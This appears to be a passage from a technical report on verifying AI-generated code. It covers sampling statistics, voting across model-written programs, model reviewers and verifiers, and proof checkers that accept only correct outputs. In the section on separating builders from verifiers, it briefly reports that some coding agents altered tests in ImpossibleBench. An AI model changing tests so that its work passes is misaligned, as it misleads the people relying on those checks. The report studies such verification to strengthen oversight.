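Hidden tests lose some of their value each time the team uses them. If the agent learns that its program fails on a file with Ruth and Amara Okafor, it might fix the rule for ties or just add a special case for that file. Sion and April would therefore give the agent only a failing input, what the program did and which requirement it broke, not the test itself. The team can then check the repair with other files that contain ties.

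## What can repeated sampling establish, and at what cost?

No practical test suite catches every faulty program, so a team may want to know how often the model writes a faulty one. The team can run the model many times on similar tasks and count the correct programs. This gives the model's success rate, but it doesn't establish whether the particular program the team ships is correct.

### A success rate is not a correct program

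If a model writes a correct sorting program 99 times out of 100, the program on the developer's disk is still either right or wrong. If it's wrong, everybody who installs it gets the same fault. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, say that any program is either correct or incorrect from the start, because software doesn't wear out like a machine part. It seems to fail at random only because its inputs arrive at random. For example, a sorting program that mishandles customers with the same surname fails on every file where the mistake affects the result, and on no others.

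The share of a model's programs that are faulty is a different failure rate from the share of inputs on which a particular program fails. If 1 percent of the programs are faulty, each faulty program might fail on every input or only once a year.

The model's failure rate is useful for choosing between models, estimating how much code reviewers will send back, and deciding whether to accept a model update. If the model runs in every build, the rate also helps predict how many builds will be faulty. But deciding whether to install a particular build requires evidence about that build.

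### How many draws does a bound take?

Zhou's formula for replay checks also applies here. If n independent draws are all correct, the model's rate of faulty programs is below roughly 3/n at 95 percent confidence. For 300 draws, that bound is about 1 percent, since a model with that rate would get all 300 right only 4.9 percent of the time. A bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 draws, all of them correct. If one draw is faulty, the 1 percent bound takes about 470 draws instead of 300.

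Repeated sampling also requires a way to judge every program. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, point out that a human can check a few results, but thousands need an automatic oracle, which usually checks only some of the conditions for correctness. If the oracle catches 80 percent of faulty programs, 300 draws without an alarm put the bound on the share of faulty programs at about 1.25 percent, but the team probably won't know the oracle's detection rate.

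### Has an update made the model worse?

Suppose a team gets 90 correct programs from 100 tasks before a model update and 85 from 100 afterwards. This is weak evidence of a decline, because even if the update changed nothing, two batches of 100 would differ by at least five about a third of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a drop of 14 percentage points to a gain of 4.

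Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes that tests of AI agents have a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases like this. An update fails if the drop is statistically significant and big enough to matter. It passes only if the drop isn't significant and the sample was large enough to detect a real one. To find the right size, let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates before and after the update. The number of draws per version is about

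n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where z_α and z_β depend on the false alarms and missed declines that the team will accept. With a two-sided 5 percent test and an 80 percent chance of detection, (z_α + z_β)² is about 7.85. Detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent then takes about 680 draws per version. (A test that looks only for declines needs about 540.) With 100 draws per version, the team would detect that fall only about one time in five.

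Large declines are much easier to detect. Bhardwaj imagines a support agent that routes 93 percent of tickets correctly before an unannounced model update and 71 percent after it. About 44 draws per version would probably be enough to detect that drop.

The cost depends mostly on the price of a run. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run with a frontier model costs $5 to $15, but 7,605 trials in the *AgentAssay* experiments cost $227, or about three cents each. The table uses prices of three cents and $10 per run and leaves out the cost of judging the results.

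| What the team wants to know | Runs | At 3 cents | At $10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the failure rate below 1%? (no failures) | 300 | $9 | $3,000 |
| Is it below 0.01%? (no failures) | 30,000 | $900 | $300,000 |
| Has success fallen from 93% to 71%? | 88 | $3 | $880 |
| Has it fallen from 90% to 85%? | 1,360 | $41 | $13,600 |
| Has it fallen from 90% to 89%? | 29,500 | $885 | $295,000 |

A team can save runs by stopping early. In a sequential test, it calculates after each run how much better one hypothesis explains the results than the other, and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a 90 percent success rate is acceptable and 80 percent is not. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100, while the sequential version needs about 54 on average by Bhardwaj's formulas. (The paper's worked example puts the figure for a bad model at 34, which doesn't follow from them.)

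Bhardwaj's other savings need more caution. One technique compares "fingerprints" of how the agent worked, such as which tools it used. In one experiment, it detected 86 percent of changes, while pass rates detected none. But an agent can change its methods without getting worse. Another analyses recorded runs, so it needs no new model calls, but it can't show how an updated model behaves.

Running both versions on the same tasks is a more dependable way to reduce the sampling needed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) used 104 booking tasks to compare a model before and after extra training. Its success rate rose from 53.4 to 62.7 percent, with a standard error of more than 3 points on each figure. If each version had run on a separate, unrelated set of tasks, the gain would have had a standard error of about 4.8 points. Comparing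 task by task reduced it to 1.1, because an easy task is usually easy for both versions.

### Sampling until the estimate is precise enough

In SafeLLM4SE, Ortin's method for evaluating language models in software engineering, researchers report quality, stability and uncertainty separately. Quality is the average result, stability is how consistent results are between runs, and uncertainty is how imprecise the estimates of both are. More runs reduce the uncertainty but don't make the model more stable.

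The researcher chooses a minimum number of runs, a target width for the confidence interval and a token budget. After the minimum, the procedure adds one run at a time until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. For pass-or-fail results it uses the Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the textbook formula when the success rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. If the model succeeds 90 percent of the time, narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 percentage points takes about 140 runs.

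Ortin tried this on two models, using a high temperature to increase the variation. Each run attempted all 164 HumanEval problems once, and the goal was to estimate the average score to within plus or minus half a point. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached that precision after the minimum of 30 runs, with an average of 93.4 percent. A small Qwen coding model varied more and needed 67 runs, or 10,988 programs, for an average of 82.4 percent. The 11-point gap had an interval of 10.3 to 11.6, so there is little doubt that Gemini did better on these problems.

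Ortin says researchers shouldn't declare a winner when the interval for a difference includes both a meaningful advantage and no advantage. The reporting standard also requires the exact model version, date, prompts, settings and number of tokens, so that others can tell what the figures apply to.

### At least once, or every time?

Developers of coding models often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Another measure, *pass^k*, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt has a 95 percent chance of success, at least one of ten is almost certain to succeed, but all ten succeed only about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). At 50 percent per attempt, *pass@10* is 99.9 percent and *pass^10* is 0.1 percent.

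A team that runs the model in each weekly build needs pass^k, because every build has to work. Pass@k is useful when something, such as a proof checker, can reliably identify a successful attempt.

Researchers usually run each task m times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs would qualify. Bjarnason and colleagues give the formulas, in which C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m:

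pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

averaged over the tasks. With 18 successes in 20 runs, pass^5 comes to 55 percent. Simply raising the observed rate to the fifth power gives 59 percent, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too optimistic on average.

The two measures can rank models differently. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), models attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9 percent, but its pass^20 was 17.6 percent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra was second, at 46.9 percent, although it ranked only fifth on average success. These pass^20 figures use the optimistic shortcut, which gives a task 36 percent credit for 19 successes out of 20. For coding agents, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that scores typically fall to between a half and a third when all three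 attempts must succeed instead of one.

An average success rate isn't enough to calculate either measure. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3 percent of attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on about one task in 48,000. Its actual result means it solves some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

### Retrying until the tests pass

In practice, a team often keeps generating programs until one passes its tests. Let p be the chance that a draw is correct and b the chance that a faulty program passes, and assume that correct programs always pass. With p = 0.5 and b = 0.2, 100 draws give 50 correct programs, which all pass, and 50 faulty ones, of which ten pass. Ten of the 60 passing programs are therefore faulty. In general, the faulty share is

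(1 − p)b / (p + (1 − p)b).

The number of retries doesn't appear in the formula. Retrying makes the team more likely to get a program that passes, but it doesn't make that program more likely to be correct.

| Chance that a draw is correct (p) | Chance that a faulty program passes (b) | Faulty share of passing programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 64.3% |
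| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.3% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a limited number of attempts. If a draw is correct and accepted with probability a, and accepted at all with probability s, the chance of ending up with a correct program after at most N draws is

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

In the second row of the table, the chance of ending up with a correct program is 50 percent with one draw, 70 percent with two and 78 percent with three, and it can never exceed 83.3 percent. A model that is right 90 percent of the time on its first attempt would do better with one draw than this model would with unlimited draws. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such cases on HumanEval, using the original tests to accept programs and a much larger set of tests to judge whether they were correct.

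Bertolino and Strigini derived the same kind of formula for a program that has passed T tests. If each test would expose a faulty program with probability h, a faulty program passes all T tests with probability b = (1 − h)^T. They use the formula to show why "95 percent confidence" that a program is fault-free can mislead. If 200 of 10,000 programs are fault-free and the tests let 5 percent of the faulty ones through, about 490 faulty programs pass along with the 200 fault-free ones. A program that passes then has only a 29 percent chance of being fault-free. The confidence level describes only the tests, but this chance also depends on what share of the programs were fault-free before testing.

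It's hard to measure b, but the faulty programs in the previous section suggest that it is rarely zero. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) cites a benchmark on which pass rates fell by 15 percent when researchers used 80 times as many tests.

Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to catch. Iyengar found that b tends to rise with a model's ability, but Stroebl and colleagues found that a smaller share of stronger models' passing programs are faulty. Both can be true, as the second and last rows of the table show, because the better model's mistakes pass the tests more often but it makes far fewer of them.

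Tests can also reject correct programs. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects found in a benchmark's own checks during the building of the benchmark, in which coding agents revive old software. Of these defects, 24 rejected good work and two accepted bad work, and in all but one case the model was first blamed. Wrong rejections waste attempts and raise the faulty share of accepted programs. If correct programs passed only half the time in the second row, that share would rise from 16.7 to 28.6 percent.

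Averages are misleading here too. Suppose half of the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, with b = 0.2 throughout. If the team retries every task until something passes, 33 percent of the final programs will be faulty, compared with 16.7 percent if every task had the average p of 0.5. Nearly all the faults come from the hard tasks.

The tasks that are still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be faulty, so a team may do better to give up on a task after a few attempts. If p and b were the same for every task, another attempt would be either always worthwhile or never. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each faulty program accepted, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts, even if the attempts were free, and it was zero for weak models when the penalty was high. Those models are now out of date, but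 the reasoning holds for any model and test suite where some tasks are much harder than others.

### Independent draws, typical tasks, the same model

All of these calculations assume that draws are independent. Three hundred replays with the same seed on a deterministic server count as one draw. Even with fresh randomness, attempts at the same task share its difficulty. In Iyengar's example, Llama 3 8B averages a 27 percent success rate per attempt across 128 mathematics problems. If the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96 percent of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solves 61 percent, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems.

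Repeated attempts are therefore a poor substitute for more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks whose success probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Treating the results as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points for the average, but the correct figure was 7.3. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average is

(τ² + w/N)/M,

where τ² measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty and w the randomness of a single attempt. More attempts reduce only the second term. In the simulation, even unlimited attempts would leave an error of about 6.5 points, whereas 400 different tasks with one attempt each would bring it down to about 2.5.

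The tasks must also resemble the team's real work, and more runs can't correct for unrepresentative tasks. Ortin's narrow intervals apply to the 164 HumanEval problems, and a company that writes billing software can't assume they apply to its own code. If no sample task involves two customers with the same surname, 30,000 successes provide no evidence about the program that sent Ruth Okafor two letters.

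Finally, the model has to stay the same. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states that its pass^k figures predict new attempts only for a fixed configuration. Angermeir and colleagues had to guess the model version when they repeated a study of code summaries. In the original study, an improved prompt did better than the standard one in Java, Python and PHP. In 30 repetitions with what may have been a newer version of GPT-3.5, it did slightly better in Java but worse in the other two languages. After such a version change, a team that had relied on the original results would be using the worse prompt for Python and PHP, however many samples those results included.

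### Why testing can't show extremely low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates far below one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli consider aircraft software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time between failures would have to be about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see a single failure. To be 95 percent confident that the software met the requirement, they would have to test for three times as long without any failure.

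Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. *Reliability growth models* predict how reliable a program will be after the next fix from how its failure rate fell after earlier ones. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six recorded stages of bug fixing. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Building several versions and voting on their outputs helps only if the versions rarely fail together, and demonstrating that would take just as long.

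The limit depends on how often the program runs. Flight control software may process ten inputs a second, so it has hundreds of thousands of chances to fail on a long flight. For a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, the same calculation gives 16 days of testing. A monthly mailing list program is closer to this second case, although somebody still has to judge the test results.

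Butler and Finelli assume a constant chance of failure per input, and even that assumption fails when code is regenerated. Bertolino and Strigini note that engineers who change critical software after a failed test must restart their count of successful tests, because they can't be sure that a particular fix made the program more reliable. If a model rewrites the program in every build, the count must restart each time.

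According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini look back after 20 years and report that other kinds of evidence, such as redundancy and good engineering practice, each also reached their limits as requirements became stricter.

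Butler and Finelli see two options, neither appealing. Engineers can accept a less demanding requirement or stop trying to measure such low failure rates by experiment. Bertolino and Strigini discuss a different target, the probability that the program has no faults at all. Suppose a program runs 20 times a second for ten years and should have a 99 percent chance of never failing. To meet that requirement through a low failure rate, it would have to fail on fewer than one in 100 billion runs. But it would also be enough for engineers to have good reason to be 99 percent sure that the program had no faults, however often it ran.

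## Does a second sample or a second model give independent evidence?

A team could use a language model to write several versions of a program with little effort, run them side by side, and use the answer that most of them give. Engineers call this *N-version programming*. In its original form, N separate teams write a program from the same specification, all N programs run on every input, and a voting routine picks the majority's output. One wrong program then does no harm as long as most of the others are right.

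The same reasoning applies to checkers. If an author overlooks 20 percent of faults and an independent reviewer also overlooks 20 percent, only 4 percent get past both. If the reviewer overlooks the same faults as the author, the full 20 percent get past both.

### What voting can gain

Suppose each of three programs fails on 5 percent of inputs, and the vote fails whenever at least two of them do. If the failures are independent, this happens on

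3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent

of inputs, about a seventh of the original rate.

Now suppose all three programs fail on the same 2 percent of inputs, perhaps because all three break ties by first name when the customer wanted file order. The wrong answer wins the vote on those inputs. On the other 98 percent, each program still fails about 3.1 percent of the time. If those failures are independent, they add about 0.3 percentage points to the vote's failure rate, for a total of about 2.3 percent. Adding more programs would reduce only the 0.3 points.

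### Twenty-seven programs for one job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

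Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others failed on less than 1 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with this program's rounding. Others checked for only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, not to the specification.

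Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used a casual development process and that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. They also found no sign that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, did test for it, using 20 programs by 60 programmers from four universities. According to the reply, the NASA experiment reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson's.

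The reply also reports that N-version programming reduced failures. A single program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, while a group of three that voted on the output failed on 0.004 percent, or about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been about 0.0001 percent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that using several versions improves reliability, but that engineers can't assume independence and that it is hard to measure how dependent the failures of a particular set of programs are.

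### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 23 models running in five agent programs. Each model wrote the missile program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed. Still, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

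Using different programming languages didn't prevent this. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them.

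Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This reduction is less impressive given that one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two good programs could outvote it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more ground, with 12 models and 224 contest problems. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests and then measured what share of the possible gain voting achieved:

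(reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of one program).

With three programs the share was 0.43. It was 0.44 when the programs came from different models and 0.27 when they all came from the same one. In absolute terms, the proportion of fully correct results rose from 88 percent for single programs to 90 percent with three and 91 percent with five. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. No combination of models beat the best model on its own, so a team that can make only one improvement should probably use a better model. However, most of the models were small or old, and contest problems have much clearer specifications than most real software.

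Choosing the most common answer can even be harmful. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) describes a "popularity trap", in which several models produce similar wrong programs and outvote a correct one. The models also solved different problems, so a group of them would solve up to 83 percent more problems than the best single model if someone could always pick out the correct program. A second model therefore seems more useful for generating candidate programs than for voting.

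It isn't clear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, mainly on multiple-choice questions, that more accurate models shared more errors. Models from the same developer also shared more errors.

### When a second copy writes the tests

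Sion and April tested a more common arrangement, in which a model checks a program by writing tests for it. They used three small services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. In each of five runs per service, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (the builder) received a specification and a few tests, then wrote a program and more tests. Verifiers, which had not seen the builder's conversation, wrote separate tests. Sion and April then ran all these tests on versions of the services that each contained one of 46 planted faults.

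| Who wrote the tests | Did it see the builder's code? | Planted faults caught | Wrong tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The builder | Yes | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | No | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model, fresh context | Yes | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, fresh context | Only after writing a first set of tests | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, from another provider | Only after writing a first set of tests | 85.1% | 2.3% |

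The researchers registered two comparisons in advance. In the first, the verifier that scored 95.4 percent did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. In the second, it did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 faults and worse on none. Neither result is likely to be due to chance. But the comparisons involved only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at this task.

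The builder mostly missed faults in details it had implemented correctly. For example, a payment service needs a key to recognize repeated requests, so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The builder correctly tied this key to the user but never tested for this. One planted fault tied the key to the login session instead, and another did the same with a similar marker for paging through documents. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the fresh verifier caught them in six of ten cases.

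After the runs, Sion and April discovered a defect in their own test program. It called every test without arguments, so any test that needed them failed on every program, including the correct reference version. This explained 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as wrong. The table's last column leaves those tests out. Their conclusions held when they reran the tests correctly. The best verifier caught 221 of 230 planted faults (46 in each of five runs), the builder caught 196 and GPT-5.5 caught 200.

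Even rare wrong tests can block correct programs. In the study, a rule that any failed test blocks the release would have done this in 14 of 15 runs with the best verifier, and in eight after the repair.

A bigger limitation is that all 15 of the builder's own programs were correct, so the study measured how thorough the tests were but couldn't show whether a second copy of the model would catch the first copy's misreading of a specification. The verifier used up to 126,000 additional tokens per run, which may explain part of its advantage. Verifiers that saw the code also received examples of deliberate faults their tests had missed (from the mutation testing described earlier), while the builder received none.

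### Models as reviewers

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models each judge whether 2,180 programs were correct. Half of the programs were wrong because they rested on a broken assumption. The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong programs. The strict reviewers, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones.

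The researchers combined both kinds of error into one score, the share of wrong programs a reviewer rejects minus the share of correct programs it rejects. A perfect reviewer scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. None of the ten reviewers scored above 0.15. A reviewer would score 0.15 if it rejected 20 percent of wrong programs and 5 percent of correct ones. If 10 percent of programs were wrong before that review, about 8.6 percent of the accepted ones would still be wrong. Reviewers with more information about the project might do better.

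When a model reviewer rejects correct code, the reason is often a requirement that nobody stated. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that models may infer constraints that don't exist or require a preferred style. For example, the customer program keeps people called Okafor in file order, and a reviewer could reject it for not sorting them by first name.

Asking the same reviewer several times helps only with mistakes that vary from run to run. If it misreads the specification in the same way each time, five reviews will all miss the same fault. If one objection is enough to block a program, each extra review also adds to the false alarms, as with the repeated replay checks described earlier.

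A reviewer that rewrites the code can also break it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had two models review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewers couldn't run the code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Fixed | Broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
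| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

In the mixed pairs, the stronger model improved the weaker one's results, but the weaker model made the stronger one's results worse. This suggests that a different point of view was not what mattered most, since it should have improved both pairs. GPT-5.5 gained a lot from reviewing its own work, which shows that a second sample can correct many of a model's mistakes.

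### Which kinds of separation help?

Sion and April argue that a verifier shouldn't be rewarded when the builder succeeds, and that the builder shouldn't be able to configure the verifier or switch it off. This is sensible, and standards for critical software call for similar independence among people. But the study didn't vary either condition, so the case for separating incentives rests mostly on reasoning. Some agents altered tests in ImpossibleBench, which gives the case some indirect support.

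The evidence that a fresh context helps is mixed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and collected 900 reviews. A new session of the same model did only slightly better than a review in the original conversation, and the difference could easily be chance. Sion and April's result is more encouraging, but it doesn't separate the effect of the fresh context from that of extra work. A new session is probably still worth using because it takes little effort to set up.

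A different model helps in some cases. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models. A lightweight model from another company was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Nogueira and colleagues provide the clearest support for mixing models. All 12 of their models gained a larger share of the possible benefit when voting with other models than with copies of themselves.

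Keeping the code from whoever writes the tests is more directly justified, because a test based on faulty code may treat the fault as correct behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which generated tests normally caught 25 percent of faults, but only about 14 percent when the model had worked from the faulty code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), which covered only ten bugs, five models wrote checks from requirements alone, and these checks agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test.

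Sion and April's verifiers did catch slightly more faults when they could see the code, but the code they saw was always correct. Working from the specification first also helped verifiers notice gaps in it. The researchers had deliberately left some points in one specification open, such as whether ignoring case should extend to letters outside the basic English alphabet. Claude verifiers that started without the code asked about this in seven of ten runs, while the builder and the verifier that saw the code from the start never did.

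## Can each output be checked instead of trusting the generator?

Tests, reviewers and second models all let some faulty programs through. A checker that requires a proof can do better, and it needs no information about how the program was written. For example, it takes some searching to find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check 83 and 97 by multiplying them, whether they came from a calculation or a lucky guess. In the same way, a team can use a language model it doesn't trust, as long as a small, trusted program accepts only correct outputs.

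### Checking each translation

Compiler researchers had the idea of checking each output long before language models. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998), in *Translation Validation*, proposed checking after every run of a compiler that the output does only what the source allows, instead of proving the compiler correct in advance. They applied this to C code generated from Signal, a language for control systems. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, did the same for GCC by comparing the program before and after each optimization. The checker had to infer what each optimization had changed without help from GCC, but it still validated many of them while GCC compiled itself and the Linux kernel.

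For example, a model could translate the C function from the second section, which adds 1 to an unsigned number, into Python as `n + 1`. A checker would then compare the two versions.

1. The checker works out what each version returns. With 32-bit numbers, the C function returns (n + 1) mod 2³², because it wraps round to zero. The Python function returns n + 1.
2. It combines these into a *proof obligation*, a statement that must be true if the translation is correct: for every whole number n from 0 to 2³² − 1, n + 1 = (n + 1) mod 2³².
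3. It gives the opposite statement to a *solver*, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The solver finds n = 4,294,967,295, for which the left side is 4,294,967,296 and the right side is 0.
4. The checker rejects the translation and reports that number.

If the model's next attempt is `(n + 1) % 2**32`, no such number exists, so the checker accepts it. A test with one random input would have had about a one in 4.3 billion chance of exposing the error in the first version.

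A checker that has to find its own proof can fail to find one for a correct program. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) makes the program's producer supply the proof instead. The user sets a safety policy, such as a rule that the program must never read outside its own memory, and the producer sends the program with a proof that it follows the policy. The user's machine analyzes the program it received to work out what must be proved, then checks that the proof establishes it. If somebody altered the program on the way, the check fails unless the altered program also follows the policy, so the user doesn't need a signature or any knowledge of who wrote the program. However, the guarantee covers only the policy, so a program that stays within its memory can still sort customers wrongly.

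This arrangement suits language models well, because the model can write the proof as well as the program.

### Wrong programs become delays

A checker is *sound* if every output it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts every correct output. No checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete for all programs. Designers of proof checkers usually insist on soundness, even though the checker will then reject some correct programs.

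When a team retries until a program passes ordinary tests, some of the programs that pass are still faulty (see the section on repeated sampling). A sound checker rejects every faulty program, even if the model is bad.

The model's randomness then affects how long the work takes. If a quarter of its attempts produce a correct program with a valid proof, and the attempts are independent, the team needs four attempts on average and has about a 6 percent chance of having no verified program after ten. If a task is too hard for the model, the team gets no program rather than a wrong one. An optimizing compiler can keep the slower original when the checker rejects a faster version.

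### A proof too long to read

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for programs and proofs in which a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. Reading the proof at one line a second without a break would take more than six months, but Lean's community certified it within about a day.

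The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for accepting the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the proof without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the raw proof. They worked from an exported copy, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them.

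Sutherland (2026) recorded the results of some of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. One checker accepted it in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes, both on large machines. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof.

Incompleteness also affected some of the checks. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict on the proof because they didn't support one of its data types. A third checker hit its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

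### Models inside compilers

Whether a compiler needs to check a model's output depends on whether the model selects or translates, a distinction *The New Compiler Stack* makes. A selector chooses among options the compiler already offers, such as the order of its optimizations. As long as those optimizations are correct, a bad choice only makes the program slower or larger. A translator rewrites the code itself, so somebody has to validate the result.

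LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, already has a suitable validator, *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021). It takes a function in LLVM's internal language before and after an optimization, and gives a solver a formula much like the one for n + 1. It works the same way whether LLVM or a language model did the optimizing. Running Alive2 on LLVM's own tests revealed 47 new bugs. The project also led to eight changes to LLVM's reference manual, because the developers had to settle what the language meant before they could check translations.

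Alive2 isn't fully sound, though, because it checks each loop only up to a fixed number of iterations and may miss an error that appears in a later one. The limit is there to keep the tool automatic.

LEGO-Compiler (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) relies on weaker checks. It splits a program into blocks and has a model translate each block into assembly code. The researchers proved that correct translations of the blocks combine into a correct translation of the program, but they used tests to judge whether each block's translation was correct. They reported more than 99 percent accuracy on one large collection of C functions, but a mistake that the tests miss still ends up in the binary.

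### Programs that come with proofs

Most research on verified code generation uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. In Dafny, programmers write conditions next to the code, such as an `ensures` clause that specifies what must be true when a routine finishes. Dafny turns these conditions into proof obligations and passes them to a solver. Verus does the same for Rust. Both often need hints, especially *loop invariants*, which are conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, somebody has to supply the whole proof, although automated tools can find parts of it.

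Success rates have risen quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) reported that models wrote verified programs for 82 percent of specifications in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compared the languages more directly by testing the same 77 textbook algorithms in each. In February, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3 percent of them in Dafny, 24.7 percent in Verus and 7.8 percent in Lean. By October, the system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) had settled all 77 Lean tasks.

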